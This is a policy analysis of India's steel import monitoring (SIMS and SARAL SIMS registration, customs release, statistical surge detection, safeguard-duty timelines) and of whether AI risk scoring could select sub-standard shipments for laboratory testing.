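SteelOrbis reports that importers complained that the paperwork for each shipment slowed clearance. In November 2025 the ministry responded by shortening the regular form and introducing a simpler registration called SARAL SIMS.

SARAL SIMS is open to importers of small consignments, up to 10 tonnes each and 1,000 tonnes a year, and to companies importing any quantity of steel to make goods for export. Importers declare only the total tonnage they intend to import and receive one number, which they can use for unlimited shipments during the financial year. They report what actually arrived in an annual return, due by 30 April after the year ends, according to the Ministry of Steel's *FAQs*. An importer who does not file the return cannot register for the next year.

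This is a considerable saving for a small firm that buys a few tonnes of special steel at a time, but the government gives up most of its advance information. The ministry may not learn the details of a shipment that arrives in April until more than a year later, unless it gets them from customs. Some importers missed the first deadline, in April 2026, and the ministry let them file until 31 August if they paid a Rs 10,000 late fee, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Filing of SARAL SIMS Return after the prescribed due date* (2026).

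Since SARAL importers do not name the mill when they register, the ministry's software has no licence to look up before the steel arrives. The quality control orders still apply, but officials have to check compliance later. If 650 importers used their full annual allowance, they would bring in 650,000 tonnes, a tenth of India's finished steel imports in FY26. But the 10-tonne limit excludes many orders of ordinary sheet, since a single large coil can weigh more.

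Kumar reports in *Govt eases steel imports, launches SARAL SIMS and extends key exemptions* that the ministry also cut the number of mandatory fields on the regular form from 56 to 20. The form had roughly doubled in length since 2019 and is now shorter than the original. The announcement does not list the 20 remaining fields. A model that looks for odd combinations of product, price and use can work only with the fields that importers still complete, so it matters whether these include the technical description and intended use.

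Some of the deleted fields may have been of little use. In 2019, importers who knew that Indian mills made their product had to say why they were importing it. If they could not find details of those mills, the ministry told them to write "Unaware at the moment" in that field. Importers could well provide more useful information by completing 20 fields carefully than by rushing through 56. But within a year the ministry has reduced the information it collects about shipments and proposed a system that would depend on that information.

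### Release at the port

When the coil arrives, the appliance maker or its agent files a bill of entry, the customs declaration, through the online system ICEGATE. The declaration includes the SIMS number and its expiry date. Customs officers check the number before processing the shipment, and the importer pays customs duty, the tax on imported goods and any anti-dumping or safeguard duty, according to the accountancy firm Patron Accounting (2026).

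At this stage, a missing or expired number, a missing BIS licence or exemption, or unpaid duty can hold up the coil. Customs officers may also use a computerised risk score to select the shipment for inspection. When the ministry launched the 2024 upgrade, it said it intended SIMS data to help with that selection, in a statement carried in Maritime Gateway's *Ministry of Steel Launches ‘Steel Import Monitoring System’ 2.0 Portal*.

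A coil of imported steel can go to the factory without any Indian official testing it if its papers are in order and customs does not select it for inspection. This is normal in steel trading, where buyers rely on the mill's certificate and often do their own tests. An appliance maker would soon notice sheet that cracked in the press, but a small workshop or a household buying the finished product is much less likely to discover a fault.

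### What the records contain and lack

By the time the coil leaves the port, it has produced several records.

| Record | Who supplies the information | What it describes | Measurements of the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS licence file | BIS and the mill | One product standard at one factory | Laboratory results for samples from the factory |
| Test certificate | The mill | The consignment | The mill's own results |
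| Regular SIMS registration | The importer | One planned shipment | No independent results |
| SARAL SIMS registration | The importer | Planned tonnage for up to a year | None |
| Bill of entry | The importer or its agent | The shipment as declared to customs | None |

For a regular shipment, the government can find out the declared product, origin, quantity and value, and check whether the declared mill holds a licence. It has no independent measurement of the steel's chemistry, strength or dimensions unless somebody takes a sample.

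The Ministry of Steel's *Report on import registrations during May 2025* (2025) warns that SIMS entries are unverified. The February 2024 report shows that importers registered 52 per cent of that month's value under catch-all tariff codes labelled "Others", which reveal little about the product. Registrations of goods from Japan fell from $1,731 million in December 2023 to $197 million in February. Steel trade rarely changes that fast, so much of the drop probably reflects bulk registrations or typing errors. Customs declarations are a better record of what entered the country, although they too depend on what importers report.

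BIS test results do not appear to be linked to shipments. In its account of SIMS 2.0, the ministry describes a check on whether BIS has licensed the source but does not mention laboratory data. If the link carries only licence status, a mill whose last sample barely passed looks the same on the portal as one with an excellent record. BIS could share its test results through the link to help officials decide which mills' steel to sample, though a result from last year would not establish the quality of today's coil.

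There is no sign that SIMS already uses AI. The ministry does not mention it in its launch statement, its guidance for importers or its 2025 report, and The New Indian Express reports that the draft policy "seeks to put in place" an AI-powered framework, which suggests something new. The nearest existing tool is a set of methods for finding and adjusting outliers (values far from the rest) before the ministry compiles its monthly reports. The ministry treats these values as probable typing errors, but some may be the abnormal imports it now wants to use AI to find, so a monitoring system would have to work from the original entries.

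## Could data analysis give earlier warning of an import surge?

Data analysis could probably reveal a surge in steel imports some weeks before India's published statistics do, mainly by tracking individual products and using the registrations importers file before their steel arrives. But earlier warning would have done little to speed up India's recent duties, because in both 2024 and 2026 steelmakers and officials were openly discussing the rise in imports months before the government reached a decision.

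### How surge detection works

An analyst starts by choosing a series, which is one quantity measured at regular intervals, such as the total tonnage of finished steel imports, the tonnage of hot-rolled coil from China, or the average declared price of that coil. A narrow series can reveal a change that a national total would hide, but it fluctuates more. A single 30,000-tonne shipload could double the monthly figure for a small supplier while hardly affecting India's total.

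The analyst then estimates what is normal for the series. The simplest estimate is the average of recent months. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier accounts for seasonal patterns. A more elaborate model could predict imports from construction activity, prices and exchange rates.

The next step is to measure how far a monthly figure is from normal, which analysts often do in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a monthly figure and the average, so using it puts steady and erratic series on the same scale.

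Finally, someone has to set the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches surges sooner but produces more false alarms. Analysts can describe this trade-off statistically, but the right setting depends on what officials will do when an alarm goes off.

### A worked example

This illustrative calculation uses the monthly table in the Ministry of Steel's July 2026 overview and does not describe any system the ministry runs. From April 2025 to March 2026, India imported an average of 543,500 tonnes of finished steel a month, with a standard deviation of 99,900 tonnes.

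Suppose the alarm goes off in any month when imports are more than two standard deviations above the average, or above about 743 thousand tonnes. Imports from April to July 2026 were 679, 689, 696 and 702 thousand tonnes, so the alarm would not go off. Yet the four months together come to 2.77 million tonnes, 37 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The rule misses the rise because it is applied to each month separately, and no single month is extreme.

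A cumulative-sum rule adds up moderate departures from the average. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Each month the analyst takes the number of standard deviations by which imports exceed their average, subtracts 0.5 to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 4.

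| Month (2026) | Imports (thousand tonnes) | Standard deviations above average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 679 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| May | 689 | 1.46 | 1.81 |
| June | 696 | 1.53 | 2.84 |
| July | 702 | 1.59 | 3.93 |
| August | about 721 | 1.78 | 5.21 |

The overview ends in July, so the August figure is the official April to August total of 3,487.3 thousand tonnes, reported by PTI in Business Standard, minus the 2,766 thousand tonnes for April to July. The August data therefore trigger the alarm, and officials would have had those data in September at the earliest.

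Imports stayed at about that level. The ministry's latest totals, reported by Times of Oman, imply an average of about 710,000 tonnes a month in September and October and about 730,000 tonnes in November. The two-deviation rule would have missed November as well.

Most news reports compare a month's imports with those of the same month a year earlier, which gives a confusing picture of the same period. Growth by this measure was 63 per cent in May, 58 per cent in June and only 10 per cent in July, although July's imports were the highest of the three. Growth appeared to slow because imports had jumped in July 2025.

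### Which year is normal?

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In FY25 India imported an average of 796 thousand tonnes a month, more than it imported in any month from April to August 2026. A rule that treated FY25 as normal would have flagged none of those months. Imports in April to June 2026 were 49 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, but only 6 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2024, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Monthly Economic Report for the month of June, 2026* (2026).

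FY26 may be a poor guide to normal trade because a new safeguard duty, which tends to hold imports down, was in force for much of the year. FY25 is too high a baseline because it includes the surge that led to that duty. Even with more sophisticated software, officials would still have to choose between checking whether imports are recovering from a low point and checking whether they are high by longer-term standards. They should probably ask for both.

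### Early figures that were too low

The worked example also uses revised figures, which would not have been available at the time. Over the previous year, the ministry's early figures for several months were far too low.

| Month | Early figure (million tonnes) | July 2026 overview (million tonnes) | Early figure too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 30% |
| December 2025 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 34% |
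| January 2026 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 51% |
| February 2026 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 36% |

The July figure comes from the Ministry of Steel's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for August. The December and January figures come from its *Monthly Economic Report for the month of January, 2026* (2026), and the February figure comes from its next report. The January report lists December as a month in which India exported more steel than it imported. In July, imports exceeded exports by 86 thousand tonnes, according to the overview for that month.

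With errors this large, almost any warning system would fail. If imports had jumped to 800 thousand tonnes in January and the early figure had been too low by the same proportion, the ministry would have published about 390 thousand, and imports would have looked unusually low. The reports include no explanation for the revisions, though late customs returns are a likely cause.

The problem may have eased, since the figures for March to June 2026 in the July overview match the ones first published. Still, anyone testing a detection method should use the figures officials had at the time, because a model tested only on corrected data will appear to give warnings it could not have given then.

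### What totals hide

In 2026, imports of hot-rolled coil gave an earlier and stronger signal than total steel imports. India imported an average of about 193 thousand tonnes of hot-rolled coil a month in FY26, based on the annual total in the Ministry of Steel's *Monthly Economic Report for the month of March, 2026* (2026). In April 2026 it imported about 300 thousand tonnes, the ministry reported the following month. That was 56 per cent above the FY26 monthly average, while total steel imports were 25 per cent above theirs.

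The next two months confirmed the pattern.

| Product | April–June 2025 (million tonnes) | April–June 2026 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled coil and strip | 0.36 | 0.78 | +117% |
| Galvanised sheet and coil | 0.21 | 0.31 | +48% |
| Cold-rolled coil and sheet | 0.28 | 0.36 | +29% |
| Plates | 0.17 | 0.21 | +24% |
| Bars and rods | 0.11 | 0.13 | +18% |
| All finished steel | 1.38 | 2.06 | +49% |

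Hot-rolled coil accounts for about three-fifths of the total increase. Imports of electrical sheet fell by 21 per cent in April and May, according to the Ministry of Steel. An official who saw only the total would not know which Indian producers faced more competition, or which product to investigate.

Separating the figures by country is just as useful. China's share of imports rose from 22 to 32 per cent between the two quarters, and its tonnage more than doubled, from about 0.31 million to 0.66 million. South Korea's tonnage rose by only about 12 per cent. The most informative series would track hot-rolled coil from China. The ministry's monthly reports do not break down each product by country, but officials could compile that series from customs records.

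### What machine learning could add

None of this requires machine learning, and the cumulative-sum rule can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The argument for a more elaborate method is that there are many series to check. The ministry's import portal, SIMS, covers more than 542 tariff lines. If 20 countries supplied each line, there would be over 10,800 tonnage series to check every month, and as many again for prices.

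With that many series, false alarms become the main difficulty. Under textbook assumptions (independent months, normally distributed, with a known average), a series with nothing wrong crosses the two-deviation line about once every 44 months. Over 10,800 series, that would produce about 250 false alarms a month. The cumulative-sum rule gives a false alarm about once in 28 years for a single series, but still more than 30 a month across all of them. Real trade series would produce more false alarms, because small ones often jump from nothing to a full shipload and back.

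A machine-learning model could reduce the number of alerts that need review. It could estimate normal imports from many related series at once, making it easier to tell whether a rise came from one country or from all of them, which would suggest strong Indian demand. It could also rank alerts by tonnage, price and the exposure of Indian producers. Language models could use importers' technical descriptions to sort goods now registered under catch-all codes.

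Results from forecasting competitions suggest that machine learning is more useful when the data contain many related series. The M4 competition in 2018 used 100,000 series from many unrelated fields, and none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a simple average of standard statistical methods. In the M5 competition two years later, entrants forecast about 42,000 closely related series of Walmart sales, and machine-learning methods took the top places. Steel imports also form many related series, but monthly trade records are short, and changes in duties and registration rules keep interrupting them. India also has few past surges from which a model could learn what officials consider serious. The ministry would do well to start with simple rules and keep a complex model only if it beats them.

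### Using registrations to look ahead

Better data could speed up warnings more than better algorithms could. A coil that lands on 1 June enters the ministry's published statistics in July, a month or more later. The importer must normally register it on SIMS between three and 60 days before it lands. Registrations could therefore give officials one to three months' more notice of that coil than the monthly report does.

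To forecast imports from registrations, the ministry would have to know what share of the registered tonnage arrives and how long it takes. It could learn this by matching past registrations with customs records. If 90 per cent of registered hot-rolled coil usually arrived and importers had registered 300 thousand tonnes for next month, the forecast would be 270 thousand tonnes.

The relationship between registrations and imports would change over time. Importers who expect a new duty may hurry to register and ship their orders. After the ministry relaxed the registration deadline in February 2026, importers could register the same shipments later, which might look like a temporary fall in registrations. Steel imported under SARAL SIMS, the simplified annual registration, arrives without notice of individual shipments. Registrations can also contain errors large enough to set off an alarm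 by themselves.

### Import monitoring in the United States and the European Union

India modelled SIMS on the US Steel Import Monitoring and Analysis system (SIMA), so the American system is the closest available guide. The US Department of Commerce has run SIMA in its present form since 2005. Importers obtain a free, automatically issued licence online and can apply up to 60 days before the steel arrives. The department publishes totals from the licences by product and country, and updates them weekly. This lets anyone, including a steel company preparing a complaint, follow the trade before the official customs statistics come out.

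It is harder to show that SIMA led to earlier action. The United States took eleven months, from April 2017 to March 2018, to go from opening an inquiry to imposing its 25 per cent steel tariffs, although SIMA was running throughout. A better example for SIMA's supporters is the 2019 agreement by the United States, Canada and Mexico to monitor their steel trade and consult one another if shipments surged beyond historical volumes. In 2020, after talks with Washington, Mexico agreed to closely monitor its exports of pipe, tubing and semi-finished steel. Monitoring data made such an agreement workable, but ordinary customs statistics might have prompted the same talks.

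The European Union required a similar advance document for many steel products from 2016 to 2020. The European Commission opened a safeguard investigation on 26 March 2018, three days after the American tariffs took effect, because it expected steel turned away from the United States to arrive in Europe. Provisional measures followed on 19 July. The surveillance data helped the Commission document import trends, but a public announcement by the American government prompted the investigation.

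In 2025 the European Commission set up an Import Surveillance Task Force to look for goods diverted by a new round of American tariffs. Monitoring made sense here because officials knew what might cause a surge but not which products it would affect. Neither the American nor the European record includes a clear case of an automated alert revealing a steel surge that the industry had missed.

### Signs of rerouting

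Circumvention leaves a pattern across several data series. Suppose India puts a duty on coil from country A. Direct shipments from A fall, shipments from country B rise by a similar amount and at a similar price, and B's imports from A rise too. If B's mills have not increased production, the extra steel probably comes from A. An analyst can check B's imports from A in B's published trade statistics, so India does not have to collect that data itself.

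Recent data show one pattern worth querying, an apparent jump in steel imports from Indonesia. Indonesia supplied 3.9 per cent of India's steel imports in June 2026, about 27 thousand tonnes. The ministry's chart for June 2025 does not name Indonesia, and the smallest supplier it names had 2.9 per cent of a smaller total, or about 13 thousand tonnes. If the chart names the largest suppliers, Indonesia's shipments at least doubled. The safeguard duty exempts most developing countries but not China or Vietnam, so a trader might gain by presenting Chinese coil as Indonesian. But Indonesia has a large steel industry, and much of it makes stainless steel, which the duty does not cover. The increase alone is not evidence of evasion, so an official should next check which products arrived.

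Sellers can also move goods between tariff codes. Chinese mills used to add traces of boron to ordinary steel so that it counted as alloy steel and qualified for a tax rebate in China. A sudden switch between neighbouring codes, with no change in buyers or price, would be a reason to take a sample.

India's 2025 provisional safeguard duty exempted hot-rolled coil priced at $675 a tonne or more. If many importers declared prices just above that figure, customs officers would have reason to compare the invoices with actual payments.

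Steel that has passed through a second country's mill is harder to trace. If a Vietnamese plant cold-rolls Chinese coil, the sheet may lawfully count as Vietnamese, depending on the origin rules. Recording where the steel was first melted and poured would partly solve this problem, since rolling and coating do not change that. The US government added a question about this to SIMA in October 2020, so officials can add up all the Chinese-melted steel that arrives, whichever country shipped it. India's SIMS may record only the last mill in the chain.

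SSMB's *India Plans Stronger Safeguards for Steel Imports; "Melt-and-Pour" Rule Officially Notified* reports that India already requires steel for government projects to have been melted and poured in the country. Asking importers for the country of melting would add one field to their form. They could still lie, but the mill's test certificate normally lists the batch number of the molten steel, which an inspector could check.

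### What an alert cannot prove

An alert does not by itself change any duty. DGTR, the trade remedies directorate, must first investigate and recommend a measure, and the Ministry of Finance then decides whether to impose it. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements and Indian law set the tests a measure must meet.

| Remedy | What investigators must find about the exporters | What they must find in India | Usual limit for DGTR's final finding |
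|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duty | They sell to India below normal value, generally the price in their home market | Material injury to domestic producers, or a threat of it | 12 months, extendable to 18 |
| Countervailing duty | They receive a subsidy aimed at particular firms or industries | Material injury, or a threat of it | 12 months, extendable to 18 |
| Safeguard duty | No unfair practice needed | Serious injury, or a threat of it, from increased imports | 8 months, extendable |

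In every case, investigators must also show that the imports caused the injury. Provisional duties can come sooner, though a provisional anti-dumping duty cannot start until 60 days after the investigation opens. A provisional safeguard duty can last no more than 200 days.

Import data provide only a small part of the evidence needed to answer these questions. To establish dumping, DGTR needs prices or costs in the exporting country. To establish injury, it needs the sales, profits, capacity use and employment of Indian mills, which come largely from the companies' own accounts. A surge detector would be most relevant to the safeguard test. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a 1999 footwear case that an increase must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause serious injury. It set no percentage, so exceeding a statistical threshold could support the case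 for a safeguard but would not be sufficient by itself.

A real surge in imports, like the one in 2026, may not be enough to prove that imports are seriously injuring Indian mills. Consumption of finished steel rose by 7.6 per cent in April to November and Indian production by only 4.1 per cent, so strong demand probably drew in some of the extra imports. Calculated from the ministry's totals, the average price of imported steel in November was about Rs 112,000 a tonne, a fifth more than a year before, though this may partly reflect a change in the mix of products. Indian prices for hot-rolled coil rose even faster, so foreign steel may have become relatively cheaper. But Indian mills would have to explain how imports were seriously injuring them while their own prices rose that fast.

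Earlier warning could still help. DGTR can open a safeguard investigation without a complaint if customs officers or others supply enough evidence, and a good monitoring system could provide some of that evidence. Steelmakers could start collecting evidence of injury sooner. Under strict conditions, WTO rules also let a government apply a final anti-dumping duty to goods that arrived up to 90 days before the provisional duty, if importers rushed in large quantities. Detailed records of arrivals would make such a rush easier to prove.

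### What delayed India's safeguard duty

The rise in imports that led to the current safeguard duty was public knowledge by August 2024. India Seatrade News reported that India had imported 2.69 million tonnes of steel from April to July, that JSW Steel and Tata Steel considered rising imports a major concern, and that the government was already investigating alleged dumping from Vietnam. A month later, SteelRadar reported that imports of hot-rolled flat steel had risen for the third month in a row, to 348,182 tonnes in August (*India's hot rolled flat steel imports increased by 24% in August*). By November, imports for April to October had reached a seven-year high of 5.7 million tonnes, and the steel ministry favoured a safeguard duty, according to India Seatrade News.

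DGTR opened its investigation the following month.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2024 | DGTR opens the safeguard investigation | About 4 months after the August reports |
| 18 March 2025 | DGTR recommends a provisional duty | 3 months |
| 21 April 2025 | A provisional duty of 12 per cent begins, for 200 days | 5 weeks |
| Mid-August 2025 | DGTR recommends a three-year duty | Nearly 4 months |
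| Early November 2025 | The provisional duty expires | Nearly 3 months |
| 30 December 2025 | The government imposes the three-year duty | About 8 weeks |

The provisional duty applied to selected flat products of alloy and non-alloy steel, according to the Press Information Bureau. The government set the three-year duty, counted from April 2025, at 12 per cent for the first year. It is now 11.5 per cent and will fall to 11 per cent in April 2027. WTO rules require a safeguard that lasts more than a year to become less restrictive over time.

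The first duty came about eight months after public concern became widespread. Roughly half of that time passed before the investigation opened, while the industry prepared its case and the government considered it. The investigation and the finance ministry's decision took the other half. At 123 days, this second stage was not slow by international standards. The European Union took 115 days in 2018 to get from opening its investigation to provisional measures.

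An alert could have shortened only the first half, and only if somebody had acted on it. Imports grew by 38 per cent in FY24, so a monitoring system might well have flagged the trend before August 2024. But steelmakers would still have needed evidence of injury, which usually builds up after imports rise.

The delay mattered because import volumes changed before any duty applied. Imports were 944 thousand tonnes in January 2025, a month after the investigation opened, and had fallen by 39 per cent by March. Importers may have rushed to bring in steel early and then held back, although the monthly totals cannot establish their motives.

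The later gap was entirely administrative. DGTR recommended the three-year duty in August, but the finance ministry took about four and a half months to impose it, and the provisional duty expired in the meantime. Almost all of December 2025 was free of safeguard duty, and imports that month reached 701 thousand tonnes, 65 per cent more than in November and the highest monthly figure of the financial year. The totals do not show how much of the increase came from products subject to the duty, so a link between the gap and the increase is plausible but unproven. Signing the order before November would have prevented the gap without any new technology.

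Anti-dumping cases take longer. The investigation into hot-rolled steel from Vietnam opened in August 2024, and the resulting duty took effect in November 2025, 15 months later.

### The 2026 surge

Officials noticed the current surge well before the cumulative-sum rule would have detected it. On 23 June 2026 the government planned to monitor imports for two more months before deciding on further curbs, according to Business Today's *India to monitor steel imports for two months* (2026). At that point the government had figures only for April and May. India also opened an anti-dumping investigation that month into hot-rolled steel from China, Japan and Russia. Hot-rolled steel had shown the sharpest rise of any product. If the investigation takes the usual 12 months, it will end around June 2027.

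Imports were still high when the two months ended, but the ministry chose not to seek new measures. A steel mill had asked the government to raise the safeguard duty above 20 per cent. In October a government source told Reuters that no increase was planned because steel prices were already high (Business Standard, *Steel ministry unlikely to seek curbs on cheap imports despite mills' plea*, 2026). In mid-November Tata Steel's head, T. V. Narendran, said the industry was still in talks with the government over protection, according to Business Standard. By then the ministry had known about the surge for at least five months and was weighing the mills' demands against the cost of steel for buyers.

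## Could AI pick out a sub-standard shipment?

AI could help officials choose which steel shipments to test by comparing what importers and mills have declared and ranking shipments by how suspicious they look. It could not establish from trade records that a shipment is sub-standard, because that requires testing the metal.

A good ranking would still be useful. Indian officials do not routinely test steel on arrival, so they could catch more sub-standard steel by sending a few well-chosen samples to a laboratory.

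### Signals in the paperwork

A risk model for steel would look for declarations that are unusual or contradict one another. Every such signal can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price too low for the grade | Electrical sheet declared at the price of ordinary sheet | The mill is clearing old stock |
| Unlikely tariff code | A code for flat sheets on a shipment of coils | A typing error |
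| New importer | A firm with no trading history brings in 5,000 tonnes | A manufacturer has stopped buying through a trader |
| Unusual route | Steel from a country where no mill makes that grade | A trading company combines orders at a regional port |
| Mismatched mill certificate | The certificate and the invoice give different thicknesses | A clerk attached the wrong page |

A low price is most likely to expose an importer who knows that the steel is inferior and pays less for it. If the seller has deceived the importer, the price may be normal. A model that relies on price would therefore miss many of the cases in which the importer is the victim.

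The heat number on a mill's test certificate, which identifies the batch of molten steel, allows a stronger check. A heat is often between 100 and 300 tonnes. Suppose three importers present certificates for the same 150-tonne heat, and their shipments total 600 tonnes. Some of that steel must have come from another heat. An officer looking at one shipment could not discover this, but software could find it by comparing all the certificates.

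AI would be useful for reading scanned certificates, which come in many layouts and languages. Importers already upload digitally signed invoices and packing lists to customs, according to *IT Audit of Indian Customs Electronic Data Interchange System (ICES) 1.5* (2023), a report by India's government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). Once software has extracted the figures from a certificate, fixed rules can add up the tonnages and compare the chemistry with the standard's limits. But a forged certificate with plausible copied figures and an invented heat number would pass all these checks.

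### Testing the metal

A technician usually measures steel's chemistry by grinding a small area clean and testing it with a spark spectrometer. The spark vaporises a little metal, and each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness at those wavelengths shows how much carbon, manganese, sulphur and so on the steel contains. The measurement takes minutes but covers only the spot tested. It also doesn't establish strength, because coils with the same chemistry can differ in strength if mills rolled or cooled them differently.

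Inspectors at a port could use a handheld X-ray fluorescence analyser, which is quicker and leaves the steel intact. It identifies alloying metals such as chromium and nickel well, so it can detect a cheap stainless grade sold as an expensive one. However, it cannot measure carbon, which largely determines the strength of ordinary steel, or boron, which mills have added to change a product's tariff code. Handheld laser instruments can measure carbon, but inspectors must prepare the surface carefully.

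A tensile test measures strength. A laboratory cuts a strip from the steel and pulls it until it breaks, recording the force and how far the strip stretches. For example, the common structural grade E250 must have a tensile strength of at least 410 megapascals, or 410 newtons per square millimetre. A strip 20 millimetres wide and 5 millimetres thick has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, so it must withstand 41,000 newtons. If it breaks at 38,000 newtons, the steel fails the test. Steel that passes at room temperature may still crack in the cold, and a separate impact test is needed to check for that.

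Dimensions are the easiest property to check, with a micrometer or an ultrasonic gauge. On a wound coil, though, an inspector can reach only the edges and the outer end. A 20-tonne coil of sheet 2 millimetres thick and 1.25 metres wide is about a kilometre long, and the middle may be thinner than the end. Some products also need special tests. Galvanised sheet may have too little zinc, and electrical sheet may waste too much energy when magnetised, even if the steel passes every ordinary test.

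Testing a few coils from a large shipment can miss a problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of the coils in a shipload are bad and an inspector tests ten at random. The chance that all ten are good is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. The inspector would need to test about 59 coils to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one.

### How risk models learn

Most customs risk models learn from past inspections. The developer trains the model on thousands of old declarations, each labelled as fraudulent or not. The model finds combinations of features that were more common in the fraudulent cases and uses them to score each new declaration. Officers then inspect as many of the highest-scoring declarations as they have time for.

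Researchers usually test a model on declarations made later than those it was trained on, and compare its results with what inspectors found. Precision is the share of flagged declarations that were fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent declarations that the model flagged. Accuracy, the share of all declarations that the model classified correctly, can be misleading because if 2 per cent of declarations are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is 98 per cent accurate.

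To assess steel quality, the model would need laboratory results instead of fraud findings, with each result linked to the declaration for the same consignment. India does not appear to have such a collection. If 1 per cent of consignments were sub-standard, inspectors would have to test about 20,000 at random to give the model 200 examples of failure.

### What published experiments have found

In an influential early experiment, *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) used 1.93 million import records from 2013 to 2017 in Nigeria, where customs officers inspected nearly every import. The records included the importer, broker, country, tariff code, weight, quantity and value. The researchers also calculated figures such as value per kilogram and marked importers with a poor record.

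DATE first builds decision trees, which sort declarations by simple conditions, such as a weight above 100 kilograms combined with a quantity above five. A neural network then learns how much each combination of conditions matters for a particular importer and tariff code. The model predicts the probability of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would bring in.

In the test data, 2.24 per cent of declarations were fraudulent. Of the 1 per cent that DATE ranked most suspicious, 92.7 per cent were fraudulent, and inspecting them would have recovered 49.3 per cent of the missing revenue. Inspecting the top 10 per cent would have caught about 90 per cent of the frauds.

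These results imply that the share of inspections that find fraud drops steeply as inspections increase. In 10,000 declarations there would be 224 frauds. The first 100 inspections would find about 93 of them, but 1,000 inspections would find only about 200, so about four out of five would find no fraud. A model like this is most useful to an agency that can inspect very few shipments.

DATE was built to find undervaluation, wrong tariff codes and false origins. The World Customs Organization later offered it to customs services, and describes its output as a risk of undervaluation with an estimate of the extra revenue. The full title of *GraphFC* (2023) indicates that it addresses the more usual situation, in which customs has inspected few declarations.

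More recent studies have looked for unusual patterns in trade data, and price is again prominent. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) found that the strongest predictors of an anomaly were the value per unit and its deviation from the normal price, ahead of volume. Aluminium is a closer comparison for steel than most goods, but the study concerns trade fraud, and a shipment can be sub-standard even if its price is normal.

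In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) used methods that need no past inspection results. The software grouped 100,000 trade records by value and weight, then looked for unusual prices, very large shipments and vague descriptions. It flagged 1,351 price outliers and 1,288 high-priority shipments for customs to review, but without inspections nobody can say how many were illegal. The software also found a jump in very large trades in early 2021. Bin Ramli links this to a new American law on these chemicals, though traders may have been responding to the law legally.

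The experiment that comes closest to checking product quality dealt with contaminated plastic scrap that sellers declare as more valuable plastic. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, trained a model on United Nations trade statistics for 2020 to 2024. The main warning sign was a rise in volume as the unit price fell. The model identified high-risk segments of trade with 93.75 per cent accuracy, 0.89 precision and 0.92 recall.

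The statistics contain national trade totals and no inspection results, so the model classified groups of trade, and its high scores do not show how often a container held dirty plastic. The test may also have been small, since a set of 80 segments with 24 correct flags, three false ones and two misses would produce exactly these scores. Bin Ramli also checked the warnings against company records, and this produced watchlists for inspectors.

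*Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture* (2026) describes a system in industrial use that predicts a product's tariff code. A similar tool could help Indian officials find steel registered under the wrong code. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes WebARIADNE, a European Union tool that looks for statistical anomalies in customs data. One of its methods uses Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Invented invoice values may not fit this pattern. The method needs many transactions, so officials cannot use it to assess a single shipment.

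None of these experiments predicts whether a product meets a technical standard. They suggest that AI could find steel with an odd price, code or origin, but it is an open question whether such steel is more likely to fail a laboratory test. If the two were unrelated, a highly accurate fraud model would be no better than chance at finding bad steel.

### Why some checks should be random

If inspectors test only the shipments that an AI system rates as high-risk, the system will gradually stop learning about the rest. For example, inspectors might never test steel from a well-known mill because it has a low risk score. If the mill's quality then drops, no failures appear in the records and its score stays low. Meanwhile, inspectors keep finding faults in steel from the importers they test most, which appears to confirm that those importers are the problem.

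*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) analyses the same difficulty for fraudulent claims. Investigators learn the truth only about the claims they investigate, so the data they use to update their model are biased. Investigating the most suspicious claims uses what they already know, while investigating others may reveal new kinds of fraud. A fixed number of investigators must divide their time between the two.

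The DATE researchers ran into this problem when they tried their model in live conditions, as trade patterns kept changing. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) then simulated repeated rounds of inspection with several years of data from three African countries. After each round, the model learned only from the items that officers would have inspected. Inspecting a mix of likely frauds and uncertain cases eventually worked better than inspecting only likely frauds.

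To find uncertain cases, Kim and colleagues used the formula

uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |fraud score − 0.5|

A declaration with a fraud score of 0.5 gets the maximum uncertainty of 1, while one with a score of 0 or 1 gets 0.1. The method also spreads inspections over different kinds of declaration, so that officers do not keep checking near-identical goods. The Institute for Basic Science, the Korean research centre involved, says the team later let the number of exploratory inspections vary with the model's performance and with changes in trade.

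Testing shipments with uncertain predictions helps train the model, but it cannot replace random testing. The model may wrongly rate a mill as safe with high confidence, and that mill's shipments would then not be selected as uncertain. Random checks give every shipment some chance of being tested and let officials estimate how many bad shipments the model misses, which they cannot learn from flagged shipments alone.

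The number of random checks can be small. Suppose laboratories can test 500 consignments a year, and officials reserve 100 of those tests for randomly chosen consignments that the model has not flagged. If 3 per cent of the unflagged consignments were sub-standard, the 100 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This would leave 100 fewer tests for suspicious steel, but officials could skip the lowest-ranked flagged consignments, which are the least likely to fail.

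### What Indian customs already uses

India could build on an existing risk-scoring system. Customs introduced its Risk Management System for imports in December 2005. The system processes each electronic import declaration and determines whether officers should check the assessment, examine the goods, do both or let the shipment through. According to CAG, customs added machine learning to the selection process in 2019-20. In January 2020 customs upgraded the office that manages these risks to the National Customs Targeting Centre, whose officers also study declarations as they arrive and issue alerts.

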